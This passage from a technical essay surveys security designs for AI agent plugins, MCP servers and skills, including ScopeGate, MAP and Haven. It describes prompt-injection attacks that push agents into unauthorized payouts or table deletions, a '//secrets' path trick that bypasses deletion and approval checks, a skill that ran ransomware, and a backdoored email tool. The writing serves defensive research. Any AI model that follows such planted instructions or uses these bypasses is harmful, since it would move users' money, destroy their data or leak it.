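A contract doesn't limit what a plugin can do outside it. OpenClaw's native plugins run without a sandbox in the same process as its central program, with the same level of trust as core code. An image plugin can therefore access anything on the user's computer that OpenClaw can.

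The registry can reject a second plugin that claims the name `openai`. But it can't catch a plugin that skips the helper and calls another vendor's code, or one that reads the user's private files, because neither action involves a registration. OpenClaw relies on code review here, and reviewers are supposed to send back any change that ties a feature to a vendor. Review covers code that contributors submit to the project, but not plugins that users download from elsewhere. For those, OpenClaw recommends allowlists and explicit installation paths.

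GitLab's advisory *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (March 2026) treats a plugin's ability to run system commands as part of the trusted boundary. In a security post, OpenClaw describes a shared library that helps plugins avoid accidentally writing outside a chosen folder, and adds that the library "is not a sandbox".

If OpenClaw trusts all the code it loads, its security depends on what it loads. OSV's *CVE-2026-41396* (2026) records a flaw in versions before 2026.3.31 that let a settings file in a project folder change the directory from which OpenClaw loaded its trusted plugins. Someone who controlled that file could substitute malicious plugins.

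DSH's `tools.restrict()` function changes which tools are visible, not what code can do. The documentation calls it "a visibility composition, not a permission boundary". To confine code, DSH has a separate sandbox that the operating system enforces, with a policy for each call. If the sandbox isn't available, DSH reports an error instead of running the call unconfined. Of the two other harnesses Dai studied, LangChain's DeepAgents has partial sandboxing, while Pi has none and leaves users to set up their own containers.

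Checks inside a program can also fail by accident. DeepAgents lets a developer forbid deletion in a folder such as `/secrets`. Dai found that the check treated `//secrets` as a different folder, although the file system treats them as the same. An agent could therefore use the extra slash to bypass the ban, as well as a rule requiring human approval. An operating system that controlled access to the folder itself wouldn't have to compare spellings of its name.

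### A payout to the wrong account

A typed contract can require an account number to be text, but a thief's account number would also pass that check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) audited the public code of three frameworks for building agents (LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex) and of Stripe's toolkit, which gives agents access to payments. The audit examined whether anything checks the values in a tool call after the model proposes it and before the tool runs.

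All of them limit which tools the model can use, but none authorizes each call's argument values by default. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs it. A developer can add human approval. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the permitted actions and the payment key's rights, but within those limits it passes on the amount, customer and other details the model supplies. Stripe's remote MCP server may add its own checks, which the audit didn't cover.

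Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a mock merchant system that included a tool for changing the payout account. When given a fixed model output that named `acct_ATTACKER_999`, LangChain changed the account. LlamaIndex failed a similar test.

Because the output was fixed, the test shows what the framework does once an attacker has fooled the model, not how often that happens. In separate trials, the attacker disguised the change as a routine finance update, and GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air each attempted the payout 10 times out of 10. Across a broader set of attacks, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action 60.3 percent of the time on average, while 15 flagship models did so 18.9 percent of the time.

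The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is an ordinary program that checks each call in five stages:

1. The operator must have listed the tool.
2. Restricted arguments, such as an account number, must match a list of approved values.
3. Any amount of money must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires protection against repeated calls, the call must come with a trusted key that identifies the request.
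5. The gate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error.

The approved list contained only `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so ScopeGate refused the payout change at the second stage. It also refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. When another model attacked it for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal, ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorized calls. In another test, it allowed all ten harmless calls, though ten is too few to show how often it would wrongly block such calls.

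An earlier version had a flaw in its third stage, which checked whether the amount was above the ceiling. The special value NaN ("not a number") passed this check because any such comparison with NaN is false. The current version requires the amount to be an actual number within the range.

The approved list is a practical problem for this tool because people change a payout account to use a new one, and ScopeGate refuses new accounts until someone adds them to the list. Mellafe Zuvic insists that the list's contents must never come from a model, since an attacker who fooled the model could then change the list too. The ceiling also covers only one call at a time, so the gate couldn't enforce the garden supplier's total budget by itself.

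ScopeGate can run inside the agent program, in a separate program on the same machine, or at a central gateway. The tests ran it inside the agent program. All three arrangements work only if every consequential call goes through the gate. A plugin that shares the host's process could bypass the gate by reading the payment key and contacting the payment service itself.

### How much access plugins have

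How much this matters in practice depends on whether plugins have more access than they need. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP applications for functions that use sensitive resources.

| Resource | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| System, such as starting other programs | 1,237 | 48% |
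| Files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that MCP applications often have excessive privileges, but these figures can't establish that. The household assistant's web plugin needs the network to fetch pages, and a plugin for the version control program Git has to start Git. If G is the set of things a plugin is able to do and N the set its job requires, its excess privilege is

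G ∖ N

The scan found what the code contains, but it measured neither set. The code may contain exactly what the job requires. Any plugin that runs under the user's account can open the user's files, so the 1,949 applications without file functions may have more excess access to files than the 613 that use them.

More popular applications seem more likely to use system functions, although the researchers conclude that less popular ones behave more aggressively. They base this on the 1,837 "API calls" reported for applications with ten GitHub stars or fewer. But the totals for all the popularity groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of applications, so these figures seem to be counts of applications instead of calls. If so, system functions appear in 45 percent of the applications with ten stars or fewer and in 91 percent of those with 1,001 to 10,000, probably because popular projects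 have more code and do more things.

A later study, *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), measured excess rights more directly. It compared the rights requested in the setup instructions of 254 database MCP servers with the rights needed by the commands in their code, classifying both as read, write or administrative. For 207 servers (81.5 percent), the instructions requested a higher level than the code required. The instructions for 47 servers explicitly requested full administrative rights, but 31 of those servers contained only commands to read data or add records. The comparison leaves out commands that appear only at run time, so some servers with a general-purpose query tool may need more rights than their code suggests.

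Automated audits could help users find such servers before installing them. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested one on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Scanning the code for suspicious patterns flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because the scanner couldn't read JavaScript. Running the servers in a sandbox flagged all nine. However, five received the same risk score despite flaws ranging from planted instructions to outdated software, and the test included no safe servers. It is therefore unclear whether the sandbox test can tell a dangerous server from an ordinary one.

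*My Credentials, Please* (2026) comes closer to measuring G ∖ N for files. Its testing tool infers what each MCP tool should be able to access from the description and settings, then runs the server with hostile arguments and fake credentials to see whether it accesses anything else. The result depends on whether the description accurately describes the MCP tool's job.

### Where to put the check

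Ma and colleagues also compared places where a check could stop a harmful database command. Suppose a reporting server and a maintenance server share one database password, and the reporting server sends a command to delete a table. A check has to recognize which server sent the command, read the command, and block it from outside that server.

| Place of the check | Knows which server sent it | Sees the database command | Can block it from outside the server |
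|---|---|---|---|
| MCP messages | no | no | no |
| Wrapper around the server's code | yes | yes | no |
| Database proxy | no | yes | yes |
| Database itself | no | yes | yes |
| Ordinary operating system controls | yes | no | yes |

MCP makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies, but the host can inspect only the tool call, which the server can turn into any command its password permits. A wrapper can inspect the command, but a compromised server could disable the wrapper.

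Their system, MAP, combines the missing pieces by inspecting database traffic as it leaves the server's process. Whoever installs a server gives it a ceiling of reading, writing or administration. If C(m) is the level that command m requires and P(p) is the ceiling for process p, MAP allows the command only when

C(m) ≤ P(p)

In the researchers' demonstration, planted text led a reporting server to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. With MAP and a read-only ceiling, the command never reached the database. On 123 working servers, MAP preserved normal database use. It added 28 microseconds to the average query and cut median throughput by 13.6 percent.

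MAP's three levels are coarse. A read-only server can still read every table its password gives it access to, so planted text could make it fetch salaries instead of sales figures. Giving each server its own database account with minimal rights would address this. Ma and colleagues call that a strong alternative, but they argue for MAP because people often don't set up such accounts.

### Tools that change after approval

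Whoever sets a ceiling or an allowlist also has to keep up with changes. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) reports that GitHub's official MCP server offered over 90 tools, whose descriptions took up more than 46,000 tokens. Some tools could delete files and logs, while others were harmless, such as those for reading proposed code changes. Most hosts gave users no easy way to select a safe subset.

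Nearly all hosts also accepted new tools while running. If a server's maker added a tool for deleting repositories, the agent could use it without anyone's approval. Errico and colleagues recommend that a gateway block any tool that isn't on an approved list, tell the user, and let an administrator review it. An OpenClaw-style contract wouldn't prevent this problem, because an unapproved tool can still be well-formed.

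Approving tools by name doesn't help if an approved tool later changes its behavior. In September 2025, someone modified an unofficial server for Postmark, an email service. The server had 1,500 downloads a week. Its `send_email` tool kept its name but began sending a hidden copy of every message to an attacker. ScopeGate would probably have missed this, because the server added the extra recipient after the point where ScopeGate checks calls. A sandbox that allowed connections only to Postmark would also have let the copies through, because they were sent as part of ordinary requests to Postmark. Users who had pinned the server to an earlier version would have been safe, at least until they updated it. Errico and colleagues therefore want organizations to review every update before it reaches users.

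### Plugins that change the consumer

The plugins discussed so far supply tools without changing the consumer, but plugins can also change the consumer's reasoning and behavior. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) describes four kinds of extension for agents. MCP tools add to what the agent can do, and subagents take over some of its reasoning. Skills give it instructions and background material when a task needs them. Hooks run at set moments, such as just before a tool call, and can change or block what happens next.

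A skill is usually a folder with a file of plain-language instructions, sometimes accompanied by scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) explains that the agent loads every installed skill's name and description when it starts. If a skill seems relevant to a request, the agent reads its full instructions. It reads extra files or runs scripts only if the instructions call for them, and it sees a script's output but not its code.

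Suppose the household assistant gains a skill for planning meals. The skill's instructions could tell the model to pay a certain grocer whenever the shopping list is ready. A table of roles would miss this risk, because the skill offers no tools and can't call any. In the earlier notation, C(skill) is empty and A(skill) contains all six tools, just as for the web plugin. However, the model is supposed to follow a skill, while it is supposed to ignore orders on a web page. Planning before reading doesn't help either if the planner reads the skill.

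The skill format has an `allowed-tools` field where an author can list the tools a skill may use. The specification doesn't require anyone to enforce it. Claude Code uses the field when authorizing tools, but Anthropic's toolkit for building agents doesn't read it. A user who tests a skill in Claude Code and then runs it with the toolkit could rely on a limit that no longer applies.

Li and colleagues call the larger problem a consent gap. A user approves a skill based on its description, but the approval covers everything the agent can do, in every later session, even if someone changes the skill's contents. In December 2025, researchers demonstrated the danger with a skill described as an image-to-GIF converter. Once approved, it downloaded and ran ransomware without another approval prompt.

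Some changes outlast the plugin that made them. Agents often read standing instructions at startup from files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. If a skill adds a line to one of these files, the line affects later sessions even after the user deletes the skill. A sandbox can stop the skill's own script from writing to the file, but the skill's instructions may still get the agent to write there with its ordinary file tool, which the user has already allowed. The host would need a separate rule that blocks the agent from changing those files or requires the user's approval for every change.

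OpenClaw and DSH allow such changes by design. An OpenClaw plugin can rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model, or take over the agent's memory. In DSH, a plugin can replace the agent loop, so the consumer that the other plugins serve is itself a plugin. A contract still keeps the provider's code separate from the consumer's, but it can't prevent the provider from influencing the consumer when the contract is designed to allow that influence.

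### ChatGPT's plugins of 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT plugins, an earlier system, had much tighter limits. Each plugin had a manifest, a formal description of the operations it offered and the arguments each one took, and ChatGPT could request only those operations. The plugin's code ran on its maker's servers rather than the user's computer. Users turned plugins on for each conversation, and OpenAI reviewed every plugin before listing it in the store.

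Li and colleagues rate ChatGPT plugins as safer than both MCP servers and skills on every security property they compare. They say the plugins have a clear boundary between instructions and data, which seems too generous. A manifest controls which calls the model can make to a plugin, but a permitted reply can still contain free text, such as the hotel page's planted paragraph.

Still, the manifest prevented a plugin from gaining a new operation without declaring it, which a skill's description doesn't do. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and shut the system down on 9 April. Li and colleagues attribute its failure to low use by developers and the public. Writing a manifest required knowing how to program, and plugins couldn't describe a procedure with many steps. Skills removed both obstacles by using plain language, but they don't have a binding list of operations.

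### Haven: enforcing a policy on unknown tools

Haven, a prototype from Brown University, tries to recover a binding description of a tool without relying on the developer's claims. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as writing a file. It writes the file but also sends the file's size to a statistics service, which its description doesn't mention.

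Haven combines an analysis of the tool's code with small sandboxes inside it.

1. Before anyone uses the tool, a program analyzes its code for every effect it could have, such as writing a file or sending data over the network. It records these in a summary called a synopsis.
2. The developer puts a small sandbox around each operation that needs one. The sandbox accepts a policy with every call.
3. A second analysis checks that the developer hasn't left an operation unprotected, and that the tool's code can't alter the policy.
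4. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with the current policy. It refuses the call or sends it on with exact limits, such as "write only in this folder".
5. The sandbox checks the actual file or web address just before the operation takes place.

The analysis is needed in case a developer forgets a sandbox. It can't replace the sandboxes, because it can't determine which file the model will choose and would have to reject any tool that might write to the wrong one.

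Adam and colleagues tested harmless and harmful versions of three situations. In the first, the agent saved a key and changed the user's shell settings, picking the wrong folder in the harmful version. In the second, a tool secretly sent out statistics while the user worked on private code. In the third, the agent published a project whose settings file contained a secret key.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
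|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox did badly because the right limits changed with the task. It blocked the change to the shell settings that the user had asked for, and it allowed the secret key to be published to GitHub because publishing there is normally fine.

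Three situations chosen by the system's designers are only a first test. The researchers also supplied a correct policy for every call, which is the hardest part to automate. The prototype works only for tools written in Rust, which is easier to analyze than the Python and JavaScript common among MCP servers. Haven can assess an unknown tool, but it can't make the tool usable under a strict policy unless the developer changes the code.

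For a remote server, the user also needs proof that the program running there is the one Haven analyzed. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies which code is running. Without it, a dishonest maker could submit a clean program for analysis and run a different one.

Haven would probably have let the altered Postmark tool through even with attestation. The tool sent data to Postmark both before and after the change, and Haven's network policy distinguishes only between sites, not between requests to the same site.
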